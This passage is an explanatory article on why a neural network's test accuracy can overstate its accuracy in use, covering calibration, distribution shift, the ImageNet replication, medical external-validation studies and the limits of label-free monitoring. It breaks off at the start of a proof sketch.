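# Why test accuracy can overstate a neural network's accuracy in use, and how to detect the gap by monitoring

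## What a test accuracy figure says

Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions that a model makes on labelled data held out from its training. Developers measure it before release and commonly rely on it to decide whether the model is good enough to use. Once the model is in use, what matters is its operational accuracy, the share of correct predictions it makes on the inputs it receives over a stated period. The two figures can differ considerably. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the common practice of testing a network on an unseen part of the dataset that supplied its training examples, which leaves out the changes that inputs undergo in use. Monitoring means checking after release whether accuracy has fallen. This is difficult mainly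 because inputs in use arrive without their correct answers.

### Class probabilities, confidence and calibration

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labeling a payment "fraudulent" or "legitimate". In a neural network, the input passes through layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one score for each class. A formula called the softmax turns these scores, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is called its confidence. With two classes, scores of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10, so the network's confidence is about 0.90.

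Calibration is agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence, and the softmax does not guarantee it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, its predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

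In 2017, neural networks were typically overconfident. Guo and colleagues showed that a 110-layer image network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched in a small 5-layer network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones and found that the recent ones were instead underconfident on data like those they were trained for. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its probabilities were less trustworthy, with a calibration error of 0.094 against 0.038. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) still describes neural networks as often poorly calibrated. A developer can correct much of this miscalibration by adjusting the probabilities on held-out labelled data, but the correction, like the test figure,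 may not carry over when the data change.

### The test set and the assumption behind it

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the network's parameters on the training data, use the validation data to choose among candidate designs and settings, and set the test data aside until they have made those choices. This division is necessary because, in the extreme case, a program can score 100% on its training examples by memorising them and still be unable to classify new ones (*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. If a team scores 20 models on the same examples, one may score well by luck, and if the team designs its next model after seeing the last score, information about the test set has leaked into the design.

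Even a clean test figure carries over to production only under the assumption that test examples and production inputs, together with their true labels, are independent draws from one distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting input x together with label y. Independence means that one example carries no information about which example comes next. Under this assumption, test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new inputs and differs from it only through sampling error. A random split makes training and test data alike but doesn't make production data resemble either. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, observe that teams deploy models as if the distribution would stay the same, although populations change with events and seasons, and the software that prepares the inputs breaks or becomes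 outdated.

### An invented factory and its 90%

Suppose a factory photographs each part it makes and uses a neural network to classify the part as sound or defective. Before release, the developers test the network on 1,000 parts, of which inspectors have labelled 800 sound and 200 defective.

| True state of the part | Classified as sound | Classified as defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 760 | 40 | 800 |
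| Defective | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All parts | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The classifier recognises 95% of the 800 sound parts and 70% of the 200 defective ones. It is right on 760 + 140 = 900 of the 1,000 parts, so its test accuracy is 90%. Weighting the two recognition rates by the share of each class gives the same figure: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. A rule that passed every part would score 80% on this test, so most of the 90% comes from the high share of sound parts. Of the 820 parts that the classifier passes, 60, or about 7%, are defective.

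A different 1,000 parts from the same line would have given a slightly different accuracy. If k of n independent predictions are correct, the observed share p = k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the invented factory, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 percentage points, to each side of the observed 90%, from about 88.1% to 91.9%. If the developers drew many such test sets from the same process and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the classifier's true accuracy in that process.

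This formula relies on a normal approximation. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) instead uses the Wilson interval, which contains the true value more reliably and always stays between 0 and 1. For the factory, the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%, nearly the same as the normal one. The choice matters much more with few cases, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier finds 88% of only 30 positive cases. The normal interval for the true rate is 76.3% to 99.6%, while the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. The factory's 70% figure for defective parts is also less certain than its overall accuracy because it is based on only 200 parts, which gives a normal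 interval of about 64% to 76%.

The standard error of a test accuracy figure shrinks only with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many labeled examples. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that about 10,000 test examples suffice to estimate any classifier's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That number covers the worst case, an error rate near one half, and about 3,500 would be enough at 90% accuracy.

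However many parts the factory tests, the interval accounts only for sampling error, the luck of which parts landed in the test set. With 100,000 test parts, the interval would shrink to between 89.8% and 90.2%, but a change of supplier the following week could still take accuracy well outside it. The interval can also leave out sources of error that exist before release. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of autism classifiers, reports that 57 correct results among 60 people would give an interval of 86.3% to 98.3%, but that this doesn't account for how the researchers selected the model or for effects shared by everyone examined at the same site. Similarly, the factory's interval would be too narrow if its 200 defective parts came from a few bad batches, because parts from one worn mould tend to fail alike and so provide less information than 200 unrelated defects.

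### Why operational accuracy is usually unknown

*DeepSample* (2024) defines operational accuracy as the fraction of correct predictions over all the inputs a model may receive in operation. This fraction has a definite value for any past day or week, but to compute it, someone has to supply the correct label for every input.

Usually nobody can label the inputs a network receives in use, or nobody does. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) connects this to what software testers call the oracle problem, the lack of any dependable source for what a program's output should have been. Labels may also come too late to be useful. Leest and colleagues give the examples of fraud, which may surface only when a customer disputes a charge, and loan default, which takes months to appear. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed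 AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists missing labels among the barriers that practitioners and researchers describe. In the invented factory, the people able to label each part are the inspectors whose work the classifier took over, and there would be little reason to use the classifier if they still examined every part.

Teams therefore rely on partial evidence, comparing reference data with a production window. Reference data are labelled data from before release or from a later period when the model was known to perform well. A production window is a batch of recent inputs, such as a day's or a week's. An accuracy estimator uses these data to estimate operational accuracy without labels for the current inputs. Labelling a sample of the window is slower and costs more, but it provides direct evidence of accuracy.

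Even if the factory labelled all 1,000 parts in a production window and nothing had changed since the test, the window's accuracy and the test accuracy would each vary by chance. They would differ by more than 2.6 percentage points in about one comparison in twenty. A team therefore has to state a tolerance, the loss of accuracy it will accept, before it can say what counts as a drop.

### Three ways for the distribution to change

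Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the test data and the process that produces inputs and true labels in use. The standard classification of shifts uses two ways of factoring the joint probability of an input x and its label y: P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is the proportion of each class, P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given input, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, classifies shifts by which of these terms change and which stay the same.

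Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays fixed. The hypothetical factory might start making more small brackets and fewer large ones, while a bracket of a given appearance is as likely to be defective as before. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them.

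Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, a worn tool might double the share of defective parts without changing how sound or defective parts look. Label shift also occurs in medicine when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, and in the pure case P(x) stays the same. For example, a customer tightens the specification, so a hairline scratch that used to be acceptable now makes a part defective. The photographs are like last month's, but some of the correct labels are different.

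Label shift is easily confused with concept shift because a change in class proportions also alters P(y|x) for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a faint mark appears on 10% of the factory's sound parts and 60% of its defective ones. When 20% of all parts are defective, a marked part is defective with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 60%. If the share of defective parts falls to 5%, that probability falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.095) = 24%, even though the definition of a defect and P(x|y) are unchanged. A real change can also combine types, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses shifts that consist of a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The type of shift matters in practice because any method that estimates accuracy without new labels must assume that something has stayed fixed, and its estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

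A shift of any type may leave accuracy roughly unchanged or raise it. A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than the stated tolerance, and benign otherwise.

### False alarms, missed drops and detection delay

A monitor uses evidence from production to determine whether to raise an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when accuracy is within tolerance, and any quoted rate must specify whether it applies to a single check or a whole period of use. An alarm over a benign shift counts as false here, even if the inputs have changed. A missed drop is a harmful shift that produces no alarm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm. In the factory, false alarms waste inspectors' time, and longer delays let more defective parts through.

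An experiment by Guerriero and colleagues illustrates all three. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, measured an accuracy of 86.1% before release, and then gave it eight successive batches of 1,000 unlabelled images. They estimated its accuracy on each batch with a pseudo-oracle, an automatic check that replaces a human in marking each prediction as probably right or wrong. They also set a labelling trigger, a rule that people should label a sample whenever the estimate fell more than five points below the pre-release figure or below 80%. From the fourth batch on, they swapped the correct labels of the digits 2 and 7. They call this label shift, but it is concept shift in the terms used here, because the same image now has a different correct answer. True accuracy dropped to about 70%.

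One pseudo-oracle, SelfChecker, used only the network and its training data. It kept estimating accuracy at 86% to 87% for all five remaining batches, and the trigger never fired. Another pseudo-oracle also used a rule about which digits could appear on which input form. It estimated 67.8% for the fourth batch, and labelling began at most one batch late. In one of the experiment's five repetitions, it later triggered labelling after accuracy had already recovered to an acceptable level.

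SelfChecker's estimates did fall after the swap, from about 88% to about 86.5%. A trigger set to react to a drop that small might have caught it, but would also have gone off repeatedly when nothing was wrong, because a share near 87% in a batch of 1,000 varies by about two points either way by chance.

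## Why accuracy falls after release, and by how much

A network's overall accuracy depends on how common each kind of input is, how often the network is right on each kind, and which answers count as correct. A test set reflects these factors as they were before release. If any of them changes afterward, accuracy in use differs from test accuracy even though the network is the same.

### Three shifts in the invented factory

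Suppose label shift raises the share of defective parts in the invented factory from 20% to 50%. The classifier still classifies 95% of sound parts and 70% of defective parts correctly, so accuracy falls from 90% to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5%. Accuracy is 0.95 − 0.25π, where π is the share of defective parts, so it falls by 2.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in that share.

The factory could notice this shift without labelling any parts. In the test, the classifier called 18% of parts defective. After the shift, it calls 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 37.5% defective, so the reject bin fills about twice as fast.

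As an example of covariate shift, suppose 10% of the test photographs were dim. The classifier was right on 72% of the dim ones and 92% of the others, so its overall accuracy was again 90%. Then a lamp over the line weakens, and half of all photographs come out dim. If the classifier's accuracy on each kind of photograph stays the same, its overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 82%.

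A simple brightness check would reveal this change, but the share of parts labeled defective might not. Suppose 20 of every 100 parts in dim photographs are defective, as elsewhere, and the classifier misses 15 of them and labels 13 sound parts defective. It then labels 20 − 15 + 13 = 18 of the 100 parts defective. This matches the share in the test set overall, so the share stays at 18% however many photographs are dim.

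As an example of concept shift, suppose the customer adopts a stricter definition of a defect, and 8% of all parts, which the classifier correctly called sound under the old definition, now count as defective. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. The photographs haven't changed, so the classifier's outputs haven't either. It still calls 18% of parts defective, and every other statistic computed from the photographs and outputs also stays the same.

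| Invented factory | Test set | More defects (label shift) | More dim photographs (covariate shift) | Stricter definition (concept shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that are defective | 20% | 50% | 20% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 82.5% | 82% | 82% |
| Parts called defective | 18% | 37.5% | 18% | 18% |
| Defective share of the parts passed | 7% | 24% | 12% | 17% |

The three shifts lower accuracy by almost the same amount, but after the label shift, nearly a quarter of the parts that the classifier passes are defective, twice the share after the covariate shift. A factory that set its tolerance only in terms of accuracy would miss this difference.

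Each of these changes could also happen in reverse and raise accuracy. If the defective share fell to 5%, accuracy would rise to 93.75%, although more than half of the rejected parts would then be sound. If the dim photographs disappeared, accuracy would rise to 92%. On tasks built from US census data, similar shifts have raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The arithmetic therefore doesn't explain why test figures are more often too high than too low.

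### Why test figures tend to be too high

A gap between test accuracy and operational accuracy can come from a flawed test, a shift or chance. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate these with a simple identity. In terms of accuracy, let A_test be the score on the test set and A_window the accuracy on the inputs in one production window. Let A_before be the model's true accuracy in the process that produced the test data, and A_use its true accuracy in the process that produces inputs in use. Then

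A_test − A_window = (A_test − A_before) + (A_before − A_use) + (A_use − A_window).

The middle term is the effect of distribution shift, and the last is sampling error. The first term also contains sampling error, along with any flaw that raises the test score above the model's accuracy on fresh data from the same source. A team can detect such a flaw by scoring the model on new examples from that source, without waiting for the distribution to shift.

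Choosing among networks by their test scores is one such flaw. Suppose the factory's developers had tried 20 networks, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and had scored each on a separate set of 1,000 test parts. The highest score would be about 91.8% on average, because the maximum of 20 independent normal draws lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The effect is smaller if all 20 networks are scored on the same parts, because their scores then tend to be too high or too low together.

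Leakage also inflates the first term, for instance when photographs of the same object appear in both the training and test data. Leakage is hard to rule out. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of networks that classify brain scans, grouped near-identical images so that copies could not end up in both sets. However, the public dataset had no patient identifiers, so different scans of one patient could still have ended up in both. The study warns that its held-out results, including calibration, may look better than results on new patients would.

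*From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, describes a network that was initially reported to detect precancer from images of the cervix with near-perfect accuracy. That performance didn't carry over to other data. Researchers later attributed the original figure to overfitting, meaning that the network had learned peculiarities of the available data. Internal validation had not exposed this, so the drop reflects a problem with the test more than any change in patients.

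The middle term tends to be positive because developers choose the architecture, training settings and decision threshold that work well on the data at hand, without selecting for accuracy on other kinds of input. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also describe underspecification, in which one training procedure applied to one dataset can produce many networks that have similar accuracy on held-out data but rely on different patterns to make their predictions. The test can't distinguish a network that relies on the shape of a lesion from one that relies on something that happened to accompany lesions in that dataset.

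Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues give two medical examples of such shortcuts. One network associated pneumonia with hospital-specific watermarks, and another judged skin lesions largely by markings on the skin. These cues raise test accuracy because they also hold in the test data, but the watermark cue is useless or misleading at a hospital without the watermark. Moving to a new site usually lowers accuracy, because the site may lack cues the network relies on, and the network can't use cues it never learned.

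Cleaning the test data can increase the middle term further. Suppose the factory's inspectors had left out of the test data the 5% of parts they disagreed on, and the classifier would have been right on only 60% of these. Its accuracy on all parts from the line would then be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 88.5%, even on the day of the test.

Errors in the test labels usually make test accuracy too low, because some correct predictions are marked wrong. If inspectors had mislabelled a random 5% of test parts, a classifier that was right on 94% of parts would have scored 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05, or about 90%. Accuracy can therefore appear to rise after release just because the newer labels have fewer errors.

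### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two public image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade, to check how far the test scores could be trusted. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has small images in ten. The team repeated the original procedure for each as closely as it could, taking images from the same sources (and, for ImageNet, from a similar period) and following the original labelling instructions. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000.

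Every model did worse on the new images. The model with the highest accuracy on the original ImageNet data fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, where the best model dropped least, from 98.4% to 95.5%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one point either way, so it can't explain the ImageNet drop.

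The results are good evidence against the worst form of overfitting to a test set, in which years of tuning fit models so closely to its particular images that the latest models gain little on new ones. Each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was about 1.7. The ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of the old test sets could still have caused a similar drop in all models.

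They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder, and they offered a simple model of the effect. Each image has a difficulty and each network has a skill s, and the more a network's skill exceeds an image's difficulty, the more likely the network is to classify it correctly. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 1, raising μ by 0.5 lowers one network's accuracy from 90% to about 82% and a better network's from 98% to about 95.5%. The networks stay in the same order and the better one loses fewer points, as on CIFAR-10.

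Average accuracy can differ by almost 14 points between test sets of correctly labelled images from the same source, depending on how the images are chosen. To build ImageNet, annotators looked at candidate photographs for a class and picked those that showed it. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who pick it. In a further experiment, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of candidates and removed mislabelled images from each. On the set matched to the original selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on the set of images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher on the set of the most frequently selected images.

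Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then found a bias in the matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten annotators, so the estimates were noisy. The new candidates probably included more unclear images than ImageNet, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A candidate that eight of ten annotators selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to have a true selection frequency below 80%. As a result, matching on the noisy scores let harder images into the new set.

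To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had scored slightly higher in the earlier measurements. They then estimated how much accuracy would drop if the two sets had the same selection frequencies. Reweighting the new images by their measured frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for small-sample bias reduced it to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

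About 8 of the 11.7 points thus came from how the new test set was built. The models did make more mistakes on those images, so the result still measures how sensitive they were to a small change in selection. It is much weaker evidence that they would have lost 11.7 points on a faithful copy of the original test. A company that rebuilds its own test set faces the same problem. After selecting examples using a noisy score, it has to measure their difficulty again with annotators whose answers were not used in the selection.

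### Measured gaps in medicine

Medical researchers distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on unseen data from the same dataset as its training data, from external validation, which uses data from elsewhere. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies that performed external validation. Most models did worse on the external data, and almost 25% of the studies reported a fall of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

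Many of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, it can stay the same while decisions at a fixed threshold become much worse.

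*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes two networks trained on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested there and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. For one of the networks, average AUROC over the eight findings that the hospitals' labels shared was 0.857 at the training hospital and 0.824 at Stanford, so it ranked patients almost as well at Stanford. The network reported a finding when its score exceeded a threshold set for that finding at the training hospital. With the same thresholds, the share of oedema cases it reported fell from 42.4% at the training hospital to 0.8% at Stanford, and the share of enlarged hearts fell from 40.9% to 13.6%.

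Oedema was also far more common in the Stanford images, at 17% against 2%, but this label shift alone can't explain the missed cases. If oedema had looked the same at both hospitals and been labelled by the same criteria, the network would have detected the same share of cases however many there were. Either the images of oedema or the way it was labelled must have differed between the hospitals. The other network did better at Stanford on partly collapsed lung, detecting 70.0% of cases, up from 49.5%.

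In Hanoi, the first network's AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 over the ten findings that the team could compare. Chapagai and colleagues consider this consistent with better labels, because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports. If so, at least part of the apparent improvement arose because label errors had lowered the network's score on the earlier test.

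Hospitals differ from one another in many ways at once, which complicates comparisons between them. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems within one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The systems are anonymous, and some may not be neural networks. The calibration slope in the table compares predicted risks with outcomes. It is 1 when they match and falls below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

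| Task | AUROC before release | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

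AUROC eventually fell by 0.02 to 0.07. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, it hardly changed in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only how well the systems ranked patients would have missed this early change, although staff act on the predicted risks. The loss of calibration was more strongly associated with missing and late inputs, a data pipeline fault, than with changes in patient demographics. These associations come from four systems in a single organisation and can't establish the cause.

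*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that uses a language model to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. The tests measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of reported events that are real and the share of real events that the system reports. Before the system was installed in a hospital's records, its F1 for current side effects was 0.92 on 263 older notes. After installation, it ran for three months on 884 new notes, and its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

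The drop of up to 0.20 doesn't measure shift alone, because the later figures cover a harder mix of tasks, combining detection with judgements about the cause of an event and the doctor's certainty. The closest comparison is for judgements about cause, where F1 fell from 0.92 for current events and 0.94 for past ones to 0.77. The team had also used the 263 older notes to choose among models and designs, which would make the score on those notes somewhat too high. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases. Those changes may well account for most of it, but the study's design can't separate their effect from the effect of choosing models on the older notes.

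*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of programs that look for bleeding in brain scans. Research programs' sensitivity, the share of real bleeds they find, was 0.066 lower in clinical use than on benchmark data. Commercial programs' sensitivity was 0.077 lower overall and 0.134 lower for bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The clinical and benchmark figures came from different studies, so differences in patients and reference diagnoses may account for some of the gap.

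A single summary figure can also hide which mistakes have increased. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a network that found 85% of cases in internal testing and 86% in a new group of older trauma patients. Its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 unaffected patients.

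Several recent studies found little or no loss:

- *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study* tested a network that reads fetal heart recordings. AUROC was 0.880 internally and 0.862, 0.895 and 0.862 on three external datasets.
- *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, includes one whose AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic. The reviewers suggest that the two groups of patients differed in how often the disease progressed.
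- *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy went from 96.4% to 98.2% at an external hospital. In the same review, a model based on movement and handwriting fell from about 82% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, to between 38% and 65% when its developers tested it on languages they had left out of training.

Taken together, the medical studies give reason to expect some loss of accuracy at a new site, but they don't provide a standard amount to subtract from test accuracy. Studies that find a striking drop or a reassuring result may also be easier to publish than those in between.

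### Benchmark questions and real users' requests

Language models have a similar problem when benchmark questions are cleaner than users' questions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares two sets of questions for a system that answers from a collection of documents. A program generated one set from the documents, and prospective users supplied the other in a survey. The generated questions were specific, well formed and spread over the whole collection. The users' questions were often a single phrase and clustered around a few practical matters, such as class schedules and exam deadlines.

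The largest difference was in whether the questions could be answered from the documents. A question that a program writes from a document is answerable from that document by construction. Nearly half of the users' questions needed live data or an explicit refusal, and standard generated benchmarks test neither. If a system handled 90% of answerable questions correctly but failed on all the others, and the others made up 45% of real questions, it would handle only 0.55 × 0.90, or about 50%, of real questions correctly. A larger benchmark of generated questions would not reveal this drop, because it would only estimate the 90% more precisely.

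*RealSWE* (2026) measures how much wording alone can affect accuracy. It takes programming tasks from an existing benchmark and replaces their descriptions with requests like those users write, which often leave out details. All seven models tested solved fewer tasks, and each lost a similar fraction of its original score. The difference between the strongest and weakest models' scores shrank from 19.8 to 15.8 percentage points. If every model lost exactly the same fraction, each lost about a fifth of its score.

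The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place on the original descriptions to second. Choosing the model with the best benchmark score could therefore be a mistake, a risk for which the rebuilt ImageNet test gave little evidence. The size of the loss varied by type of task. Vague requests seemed to be a particular problem in repairing bugs, where the correct fix depends on what the program should have done. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since even a skilled programmer may have to guess when a request omits the intended behaviour.

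### Holding out whole sites and later periods

A team can look for such gaps before release by splitting its data by source or date instead of at random. To test across sources, it sets aside all data from one hospital, camera or production line, trains on the rest, and tests on the data it set aside, repeating this for each site in turn. To test across time, it chooses a cut-off date, makes every design decision using earlier data, and scores the model on later data. In both cases it has to keep the decision thresholds fixed, or it will miss failures like the one with oedema.

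*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 29 test sets that differ from their training data and illustrate what a team can hold out. In some, the photographs come from cameras in new locations, or the satellite images come from later years and other regions. Others hold out a combination of attributes. In one set of portraits, the training pictures show mostly blond women and black-haired men, while the test pictures show mostly blond men. A network that has learned to infer hair colour from sex will do well on a random split but badly on this one.

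Hold-outs of this kind are good at exposing shortcuts, because a cue specific to one site disappears when the site changes. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested nine networks that detect heart murmurs. Their internal AUROC was between about 0.82 and 0.90, but the external results diverged sharply and differed between two outside datasets. The AUROC of a simpler model in the same study, a random forest, fell from 0.690 internally to 0.324 on one of these datasets. Guessing would score 0.5, so patterns that indicated a murmur in the training data tended to indicate no murmur in the new recordings.

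A drop in accuracy at a held-out site can have several causes. To help distinguish them, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores how closely each patient at the held-out hospital resembles the patients in the development data. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at every hospital, though more steeply at some than at others. The method also gives a separate result for familiar patients, meaning those who resemble the development data. If a model does well on familiar patients and badly on unfamiliar ones, the mix of patients explains much of the drop. If it also does badly on familiar patients, the team should suspect the labels or a difference that the recorded data don't capture.

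The number of sites limits how precisely a team can predict accuracy at a new one. Suppose the invented factory had five production lines, and holding out each in turn gave accuracies of 91%, 90%, 88%, 84% and 77%. The mean is 86%, lower than the 90% from a random split. If the lines are like draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth line extends about 17 points either side of the mean. Thousands more photographs from the same five lines would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from differences between lines. The lowest result, 77%, is probably more useful for planning than the mean.

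Few teams carry out even these checks. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Seventeen tested their models at other sites or institutions, and four more used an independent outside dataset. Another 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test set, and none of the 169 tested their models on data from a distinct later period.

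A later hold-out period also has to be long enough. In three of Kopanitsa's four systems, AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, a drop most teams would have accepted, but two of the three then lost another 0.03 or 0.04. A hold-out from before release is also limited because the people who produced the data were not yet working with the model. Once doctors act on a risk score, they may order different tests and prevent some of the outcomes it predicted, which changes both the inputs and the labels.

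A hold-out set can contain only changes that have already happened. Past data from other lines might have included dim photographs or a surge in defects, so the factory could have measured their effect on accuracy in advance. It could not have done this for the customer's stricter definition of a defect, because all its past labels followed the old definition. Once the customer announces the change, however, inspectors can relabel the 1,000 test parts under the new definition and rescore the classifier's old predictions. They would then find the 82% accuracy before the new definition took effect.

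## What unlabelled production data can and cannot show

The invented factory could relabel its test parts because the customer had announced the stricter definition of a defect. If the customer applies the stricter definition without telling anyone, accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, but the photographs and the classifier's outputs stay the same.

An accuracy estimator that uses only the photographs and outputs returns the same figure under both definitions, although accuracy is 90% under one and 82% under the other. An estimate of 86% is wrong by 4 percentage points under either definition, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 4 points under one of them. A larger production window doesn't help, because a million unlabelled photographs contain no more information about the customer's definition than a thousand.

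The same limit applies to alarms. If the factory's tolerance is 5 points, the change is harmful, but an alarm computed from photographs and predictions is equally likely to go off with or without it. If the false alarm rate is 5% per window, the alarm catches the change in only 5% of windows. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, warn that a monitor that requests labels only when the inputs look unusual can therefore fail silently. They add that with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, a detector may have too few samples to detect even some changes in the inputs themselves.

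The factory can narrow the range if it knows how many labels could have changed. With the same photographs, each changed label changes whether one prediction is correct. If at most 8% of labels have changed, accuracy is between 82% and 98%. If labels can only have changed from sound to defective, the upper limit falls to 94%, because such changes can correct only the rejections of sound parts, which make up 4% of all parts. The factory has to work out which label changes are possible from what it knows of the customer's contract, because the photographs don't show this.

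### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this limit. They assume ideal evidence: the full distribution of inputs and labels before the shift, the full distribution of inputs Q(x) after it, and the classifier itself. Without further assumptions, this evidence determines the accuracy of any given classifier if and only if it determines Q(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input after the shift. The argument has four steps:

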